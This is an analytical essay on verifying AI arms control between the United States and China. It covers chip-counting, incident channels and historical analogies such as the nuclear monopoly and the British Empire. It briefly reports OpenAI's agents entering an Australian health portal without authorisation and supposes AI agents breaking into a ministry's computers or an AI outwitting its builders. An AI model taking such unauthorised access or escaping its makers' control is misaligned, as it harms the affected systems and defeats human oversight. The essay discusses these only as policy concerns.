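In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The committee behind the original version of the plan had concluded that inspection alone would not work, because a country could use much of the same equipment for power and for bombs. Under the plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also had a secret bomb programme and did not want foreigners inspecting its industry. The two sides faced a commitment problem, because whichever went first would have had to rely on the other's promise to follow. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

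The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required much less. It allowed each superpower two missile-defence sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Neither had to admit inspectors. A nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build, satellites could photograph them, and the treaty forbade interference with the satellites. The Soviet Union cheated anyway. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large, unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

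The treaty could survive some cheating because one illegal radar would not have protected Soviet cities from thousands of American warheads. But under the Baruch Plan, a country that hid a few bombs could have ended up with the world's only nuclear arsenal. How good verification must be depends on how much a country could gain from a small violation. If one secret project could reach superintelligence and dominate everyone else, an AI agreement would need verification at least as good as the Baruch Plan needed. If AI is more like electricity, a little cheating would hardly matter, but governments would also have less reason to accept limits.

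### The dead zone

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a technology is much harder to limit when its military and civilian versions look alike and it is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to examine similar versions closely to catch cheating, and when the technology is so deeply integrated, a close examination exposes a lot of other secrets. The table applies their idea to a few examples.

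| | Confined to a few places | Integrated throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Missile-defence radars: satellites may be enough | Combat aircraft: inspectors can count them without learning much about airlines |
| They look alike | Uranium enrichment: inspectors need close access, but only to a few plants | AI: inspectors need close access to almost everything |

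In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" for arms control and place AI in it. To find out whether a Chinese data centre was running a model for planning attacks, an inspector might have to read the model's instructions and outputs or examine its weights. The same building might hold bank records and a company's most valuable trade secrets, and an inspector with access to these could steal them.

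The history of biological weapons gives some support to this argument. In 1972, the year of the missile-defence treaty, the superpowers signed a convention banning biological weapons. The convention included no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a scientist defected in 1989. The same two rivals made both agreements within months of each other, so their distrust can't explain why a violation of one came to light so much sooner than a violation of the other.

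### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for identifying military AI, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols.

The superpowers once did something similar with aircraft. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, American B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles had to look different from those that did not. The air force gave the missile carriers a curved section where the wing met the body, which Soviet satellites could see.

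According to Vaynman and Volpe, companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, and companies that ignored them could lose access to valuable markets. States could also help pay for compliance. This seems plausible for companies that sell a lot to governments, but the threat of exclusion works only on companies that expect to be caught, and a company can also profit by joining a cartel and then breaking its rules. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine broke Western export rules by selling the Soviet Union about $17 million worth of machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a trading firm exposed the sale, and the United States later banned the company's products for three years, but by then the Soviet Union had the machines.

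States would have weaker reasons to comply with limits on military AI than with limits on nuclear weapons. A watermark can identify a declared military system, but a missing watermark doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a government could hide a military system by leaving off the mark. The Soviet Union could use satellites to observe every B-52 on an airfield, whereas nobody can examine every model in every data centre.

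The cartel would probably work best for systems that their owners want rivals to recognise. A country that uses AI to watch for missile launches doesn't want anyone to mistake that system for part of an attack, so it would gain from marking it. The cartel would do much less to limit a race to superintelligence, because the most dangerous project might belong to a company with no military purpose.

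### Counting chips

Governments could avoid the problem of telling military from civilian AI by limiting the compute used to train any large model, whatever its purpose. Like enriching uranium, and unlike writing most software, training a frontier model requires physical equipment that is hard to obtain. It takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

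In July 2025, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, which examines how states could check compliance with such agreements. They are cautiously optimistic about rules for large-scale AI, but find that the methods that best protect secrets need more research. The same month, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still detect a violation. But Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

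Some checks are possible already. Satellites can find very large data centres, chipmakers have sales records, and inspectors can count the chips at sites a country declares. Sending a chip a message and timing the reply can also show roughly where it is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. This requires the chip to hold a secret key that its owner can't copy to another machine.

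Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint that identified the model it was training without revealing the model's contents. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would later pick a few fingerprints at random and rerun those parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results didn't match the fingerprints, the developer would have lied about the run. Existing chips were not designed to stop their owners from falsifying the fingerprints, so a rival government would probably want new or modified chips.

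Random checks can work very well on registered chips. If a forbidden training run used a tenth of them, a random check of 50 would include at least one more than 99 percent of the time. But inspectors would never check a chip that nobody had registered. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 smuggling would supply 7 percent of China's advanced compute and data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad would supply nearly a third. By that estimate, which predates the new American restrictions of November 2026, inspectors who visited only declared sites in China could miss almost 40 percent of the total. They could inspect the rented chips if the host countries agreed, but the smuggled ones would be much harder to find.

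The chance of catching a hidden project also depends on how long inspectors have to find it. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month. If the project needs a year to produce a dangerous lead, the probability that they catch it in time is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent. If it needs only three months, the probability falls to about 49 percent.

All of these methods would become less effective as training takes less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, even without better chips, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years and fewer than 200 in six, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room.

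A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 shows how far states might have to go in response. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and it would restrict research into more efficient training. Rules this strict would affect many universities and ordinary businesses, so the dead zone problem would return.

Limits on compute could still gain several years. A small secret project might reproduce an old frontier model, but it could not run 10,000 copies of a new one to automate AI research, because that would take a lot of chips.

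### Does counting chips mistake AI for a weapon?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject arms control for AI. They argue that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a "category error". AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, energy and talented people. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to welcome any limit that slows the leader, and to cheat while American companies obey the law. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the "category error" argument, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

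The objection is strong against a treaty that bans only military AI, but weaker against limits on compute, which don't require anyone to know what a model is for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already account for enriched uranium in civilian plants, even though uranium, like compute, isn't itself a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg reply that nuclear cooperation under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme sometimes helped countries build weapons. That is a good reason to be careful about sharing technology under an AI agreement, but countries can agree to limit compute without sharing any technology.

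Their own proposal also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, remote access to them and the tools to make them. They admit that current enforcement is poor, citing fraud charges in Singapore over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. If governments can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also struggle to keep chips out of China. But denial can slow a rival down even if some chips get through, while a single hidden project might defeat a treaty.

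The concern about cheating is partly justified. The Soviet Union violated both the missile-defence treaty and the biological weapons convention, but only the second violation gave it a large secret arsenal. Governments should therefore expect some cheating and sign only agreements that would be worth having despite it.

### Slowing down together

Several groups want states to go further and slow the development of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. According to polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues concede that the lack of a way to verify a pause could prevent one even if it were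 in every state's interest. Their model also suggests that states will accept a pause more readily if the winner of the race gains a smaller advantage over the loser.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, and finally global cooperation. If the American lead is only two or three months, as The Cipher Brief estimated, democracies that slowed down alone would gain little time for safety work before China caught up. An agreement with China would allow a longer slowdown, but American companies would be giving up their lead in exchange for a Chinese promise, so they would need good verification first. Amodei's approach depends on both governments wanting inspections, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them.

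### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither the United States nor China is close to limiting compute. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, says the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing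 the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

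The United States and China seem to want different things from their AI dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had set out more formal goals in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: shared grades of risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, consequences for failing to report them, and a voice for more countries. The last goal looks particularly hard to reconcile with American policy, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

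Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This gives the dialogue senior leadership but also makes it easier for a quarrel over chips to disrupt discussions about safety.

The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not a session of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed the exchange for the 27th. No public confirmation has surfaced that it took place.

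After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. Either rule would be very hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

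### An AI hotline

The incident channel is more promising, since a government has its own reasons to explain an accident before a rival mistakes it for an attack. A comparable channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was a teleprinter link, and the agreement specified its route, equipment and backup radio circuit.

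In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would need to carry this kind of message if, say, an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese ministry's computers.

Public statements about the AI channel contain far less detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they left out who would staff it, what counted as an incident and what should happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline didn't need a definition of an incident, because the leaders could use it whenever they liked. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the superpowers promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that risked setting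 off a nuclear weapon. That category was narrow and covered weapons held by their own armed forces, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a company that hasn't noticed it.

Experts disagree about where to set the threshold for warnings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online system in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese health portal instead of Australia's, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had reached individual patients' records. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials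 stop taking them seriously, but a high one would leave out intrusions that look like espionage.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks the AI channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. They might keep talking during a crisis more easily than ministers, because answering a technical query is less of a political gesture than taking a minister's call.

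## Why do historians and theorists disagree?

Most arguments about AI strategy depend on a historical comparison, because no government has ever had to deal with a superintelligent machine. For example, the Cold War hotline is a good model for an AI hotline only if AI accidents are similar enough to nuclear accidents. Writers who agree on most of the facts about chips and models often recommend different policies because they compare the rivalry to different episodes, including the nuclear arms race, the decline of the British Empire and the spread of electricity.

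### An arms race or a pair of empires?

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to the early nuclear age. He wrote in June, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Ferguson thinks President Xi could reasonably fear a disastrous American cyberattack and decide to act first. Xi's obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the chipmaker TSMC. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight.

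To avoid this, Ferguson wants the two countries to agree on arms control for AI and stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. His shorter article for The Free Press, *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), makes the same comparison with the Cold War. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others will match Mythos within six to eighteen months, so governments would have to move far faster this time.

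In October 2026 Ferguson turned to a different precedent, the British Empire. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* with Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, he described the United States and China as a new kind of empire. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they argue that Britain dominated the world less through the land it owned than through coaling stations, the Suez Canal and undersea telegraph cables, which other countries had to use. Washington and Beijing have a similar hold over chips, minerals and models. Empires usually fall because they run out of money, popular consent or loyal elites while defending what they have, and seldom because of invaders.

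On this view, the contest may depend on which country can afford it, not on which reaches AGI first. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a partial Chinese translation, bases this claim on a "trilemma": a great power can have any two of a technological lead, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to pay for all three. Britain faced this choice before the First World War. In 1906 it launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while also introducing old-age pensions.

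The *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb suggest opposite conclusions about the value of a breakthrough. If Mythos is like the bomb, it gives the United States a power that China lacks. If it is like the *Dreadnought*, it makes the leader's older models and data centres less valuable and lets a follower start almost level.

Ferguson's two precedents also imply different timescales. A frightened rival might attack within months, but debt usually weakens a country over decades. The *Foreign Affairs* essay tries to reconcile them by claiming that empires now rise and fall at the speed of machines. This is hard to accept for the fiscal argument, because interest and pensions come due on the same schedule however fast AI improves. Still, both works recommend arms control for AI, so the choice of precedent here affects the reasons for the policy more than the policy itself.

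### Debt, population and national power

The argument about debt is older than the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Ferguson (2025), in *Ferguson’s Law*, proposed that a great power risks losing that status once it spends more on servicing its debt than on defence. By June 2026 he was writing, more strongly, that such a power "will not be great for much longer". The United States passed this threshold in 2024, when it paid about $881 billion in interest and $874 billion for defence.

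British history gives this law mixed support. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's debt was about twice the size of its economy, and for decades it spent more on interest than on its army and navy, yet it remained the world's leading power. In 1945 its debt was about two and a half times the size of its economy, but it also had much stronger rivals than before and owed a lot of money abroad, some of it in dollars. It lost most of its empire over the next twenty years.

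The commentator Andrew Watt objects that American debt calls for prudent policy but is not a crushing burden, because the United States borrows in its own currency. He thinks the *Foreign Affairs* article confuses a shortage of money with a shortage of real resources, such as workers and materials. A government that can issue dollars can always pay its debts in dollars, but issuing them may cause inflation and doesn't give it more electricity for its data centres.

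Ferguson and his co-authors worry that the AI race will strain American finances, but Harold James, who teaches history at Princeton, thinks the United States is counting on AI to rescue them. In an essay from September 2026, he notes that American government debt has passed $40 trillion and that voters won't accept the taxes or spending cuts needed to control it. Faster growth from AI could let the country avoid both default and high inflation. China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion in 2025 to 1.26 billion in 2050, and its leaders hope that robots will replace the missing workers.

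James's account suggests that neither government would stop just because the other did, since each wants AI for domestic reasons. But those domestic goals don't require superintelligence. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the American government borrows about $2 trillion a year, which adds 5 percent to a debt of $40 trillion. If the economy also grew by 5 percent a year in cash terms, the debt would stop rising relative to it. With inflation at 2 percent, that means real growth of about 3 percent, roughly a percentage point more than official forecasters usually expect. Deficits may grow as the population ages, so the growth needed is probably higher, but an ordinary general-purpose technology might be enough to produce it.

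A treaty that prohibited only superintelligence could therefore leave both countries with most of the AI they need at home. James thinks the obstacle is that Trump and Xi believe, sensibly, that AI is useful, but also that it will give whoever controls it almost absolute power. He compares their willingness to risk catastrophe with the old defence of Stalinism, that rapid modernisation would justify terrible suffering. This is a moral comparison and doesn't predict much. The suffering under Stalin was certain and mostly within one country, whereas an AI disaster is only possible and could affect everyone.

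In ChinaTalk's *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, Kennedy gives a more general account of national power, emphasising the state's capacity to raise taxes and enrol men to fight. If James is right, Washington hopes AI will expand the economy it taxes, and Beijing hopes AI will make up for a shortage of people. One of Kennedy's own warnings is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts of decline. His 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* warned the United States about "imperial overstretch". Four years later, the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a serious rival. Kennedy had seen severe problems in the Soviet Union too, but a country in financial trouble can still win if its rival is in worse trouble.

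### How to test a comparison

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the comparisons behind American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. Many of President Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where the United States had saved the South from a communist attack but had provoked China by advancing towards its border. Khong argues that this comparison helps explain why Johnson sent ground troops but limited the bombing of North Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, challenged the comparison but lost the argument. He pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government, United Nations support and an obvious invasion to resist, while South Vietnam had none of these.

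Khong found that leaders tend to choose comparisons based on superficial similarities and keep them even when evidence counts against them. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt recommend that officials write down how a precedent resembles the present and how it differs before relying on it.

The next step is to ask which similarities and differences the conclusion depends on. A comparison supports a forecast only if the similarities helped cause the original outcome and none of the differences would prevent it from happening again. Vietnam and Korea were both divided Asian countries with communists in the north, but Johnson could not tell from those similarities whether the government in Saigon would survive.

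Neustadt and May also suggest asking what new evidence would change one's mind. This question is especially useful for AI, because people can adjust almost any comparison to fit the latest model.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He admits the analogy is imperfect. He forecasts that China may act first unless the United States restrains itself.

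In both situations, one country has a capability that its main rival fears and can't yet match. The leader can also lose its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Anthropic now accuses Chinese companies of using distillation to extract American innovations. The table lists some differences that affect whether the weaker state is likely to attack first.

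| | Nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | American AI lead, 2026 | Effect on the risk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What protects the weaker state | A huge army in Europe, but no nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Lower now |
| How long the lead lasts | Four years | Six to eighteen months, by Anthropic's estimate | Lower now |
| What the weaker state could seize | Nothing that would have stopped American bomb production | Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips | Higher now |
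| How the leader behaves | With striking restraint, according to Ferguson | It says it wants global dominance in AI | Higher now |

The Soviet Union did not attack, so the similarities between the 1940s and today suggest, on their own, that China won't either. Ferguson bases part of his forecast on "the paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader", but that description fits Stalin at least as well as Xi. Taiwan's chip industry and American behaviour make an attack more likely now, and both are differences from the 1940s. Ferguson may be right to fear a crisis over Taiwan, but the comparison with the atomic bomb adds little to his case.

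Stalin's inaction offers little reassurance, however, because he had no practical way to destroy American bomb factories. We can't tell what he would have done if the most important one had been just off the Soviet coast. China's nuclear weapons give it less reason to fear an American attack, but they may also make it bolder over Taiwan.

The monopoly is also a poor precedent for the arms control that Ferguson recommends. He writes that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, then argues that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind. But the Soviet Union was also behind when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. Chinese leaders might decide differently if they thought they had little chance of catching up, or feared a cyberattack more than Stalin feared the bomb. Ferguson needs a reason like these, because the precedent alone suggests that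 China will build its own Mythos before it negotiates.

The American nuclear monopoly also gives little support to those who expect a lead in AI to let the United States dictate terms. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin, even though only the United States had the bomb. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but the blockade continued until the following May. By then an airlift had shown that the city could survive. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and little desire to use them in a dispute over Berlin. An AI monopoly might be more useful, because a government with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a model and use them without killing anyone.

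It was also clear when the nuclear monopoly ended. The Modern War Institute essay describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test. Even then, some senior American officials didn't believe the result until they saw more intelligence. Nothing comparable would reveal that China had caught up in AI.

The question Neustadt and May recommend has a fairly clear answer here. The longest period in Anthropic's estimate will have passed by the end of 2027. If China has matched Mythos by then and has not moved against Taiwan, Ferguson's forecast will look much weaker, although one peaceful outcome would not prove the danger was small.

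### Historians and theorists on the same side

Historians and theorists don't form opposing camps in these disputes. Ferguson and James are both historians, but they disagree about how debt affects the race. Fearon and Ding are both political scientists who doubt that AI will bring sudden dominance, but Fearon argues mainly from theory and Ding from the history of three industrial revolutions. Geist trained as a historian, but one of his strongest arguments for the survival of nuclear deterrence comes from computer science.

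The same person can also use different precedents without changing profession. In 2025 Schmidt helped to write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compared the AI rivalry to mutual assured destruction and warned that one state might gain a decisive lead. A year and a half later, he compared the rivalry to empires and asked who could pay. The two comparisons are compatible, since a state might run out of money before it reached superintelligence, but they would lead a government to watch for different things.

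Historians and theorists also need each other's work. The method in *Thinking in Time* can produce a long list of differences, but we need a theory of what caused the original outcome to tell which ones matter. Fearon's model of preventive war, for example, suggests looking at how far and how fast power will shift and what a war would cost. Theorists need history just as much. Theory alone could not have shown how often states fail to balance, which the historian Paul Schroeder found by studying the historical record.

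### Four sources of disagreement

Many of these disputes are about what AI is. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece treats AI as a technology that improves continuously, with no threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage, but Ferguson treats Mythos almost as a new weapon. Even writers who choose the same precedent can disagree because they differ on how fast AI will develop. The Atlantic Council compares AI to the Second Industrial Revolution, but thinks AI is moving much faster and leaving governments far less time to adapt. Ding studied the same revolution and concluded that such technologies take decades to change which country leads.

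The Modern War Institute essay takes a middle position. It finds the nuclear analogy compelling if superintelligence produces a "wonder weapon" or transforms economic growth, but says that even a powerful AI might not have much effect overnight. People may recognise superintelligence only gradually, unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, whose effects everyone could see. The essay adds that an atomic bomb has no will of its own. If an AI system could outwit the people who built it, Cold War methods for controlling weapons would be a poor guide to controlling it, even if deterrence worked well between governments.

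Historians and theorists also disagree about whether states respond to what a rival can do or to what they believe about it. Kennedy's comparison of Britain's two rising rivals, Germany and the United States, suggests that both matter. American growth was easier for Britain to accept partly because the United States was much farther away, and partly because the two countries shared a language and political tradition. Beliefs about Germany also varied within Britain. When the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe toured the factories of the Ruhr around 1908, he saw their chimneys as guns pointing at England, while many British liberals saw German industry as a source of customers.

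AI removes some of the protection of distance, since a cyberattack can cross the Pacific as easily as the North Sea. China and the United States also lack the common language and political system that reassured Britain about the United States. By Kennedy's reasoning, they have more reason for suspicion than Britain and the United States had, although he was not discussing AI. Beliefs still matter greatly. Ferguson thinks press reports have almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the American war against Iran, but that they frighten China anyway.

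The origin of such beliefs is less clear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies spread the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Kennedy thinks the hostility of newspapers before 1914 was mostly a result of the changing balance of power, not its cause. In the 1890s, British papers had been at least as rude about France and Russia, which later became Britain's partners, as about Germany. If he is right and AI is similar, calmer language from companies would help less than their critics hope.

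People also disagree because some use the past to explain the present and others use it to recommend a policy. An article in The Cipher Brief recommends that governments copy Cold War arms control instead of the Manhattan Project. That can be good advice even if AI differs from nuclear weapons in some ways, but AI must share the features that made arms control work. This is a problem for the recommendation because negotiators usually need something definite to limit, such as a number of missiles, and an AI that improves continuously with no clear threshold is harder to limit.

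Ferguson uses both kinds of comparison in one paper. He takes his diagnosis from the late 1940s, when only one superpower had the bomb, and his remedy from the 1970s, when both had thousands. The remedy could still work, but the agreements of the 1970s are not evidence that an agreement is possible while one side is well ahead.

Finally, writers disagree about what counts as evidence for something that has never happened. Historians can point to real decisions by real governments, but they also choose the cases. Ferguson has used the bomb and the British Empire as precedents, but he has also compared AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, and workers whose jobs AI can do to the horses that engines replaced. In Noema's *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, an interview about American politics, he used the late Roman Republic. With so many precedents to choose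 from, he has to explain why the one he picks fits better than the others.

Historical statistics can mislead too. Ferguson compares the world's roughly 12,300 nuclear warheads with its 436 working reactors to argue that people put a dangerous technology to military use more readily than to peaceful use. But a reactor is an enormous power station, while a warhead can fit on a truck, so the counts are a poor measure of how much effort or money went into each.

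Theorists avoid the problem of choosing cases by working out what follows from stated assumptions, but someone then has to show that the assumptions are true. Tests of current AI models provide direct evidence about AI, but not about how a frightened president would react to it. A reader who trusts only one of these methods will probably be too confident. A forecast of war that follows from a plausible theoretical model, fits several past cases chosen by different people, and matches what governments are doing now deserves much more weight than a forecast that meets only one of these conditions.

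Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, suggest that this list of four disputes is incomplete. They argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people can coexist with it while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and relations between rivals are stable enough to make this possible. Two advisers could agree about how fast AI will improve, what drives states, what a comparison is for and which evidence to trust, yet still differ over which of these conditions they most fear will fail. One who fears losing control of AI more than losing to China might accept a smaller American lead in return for more time to make AI safe, while the other might think that trade-off reckless.
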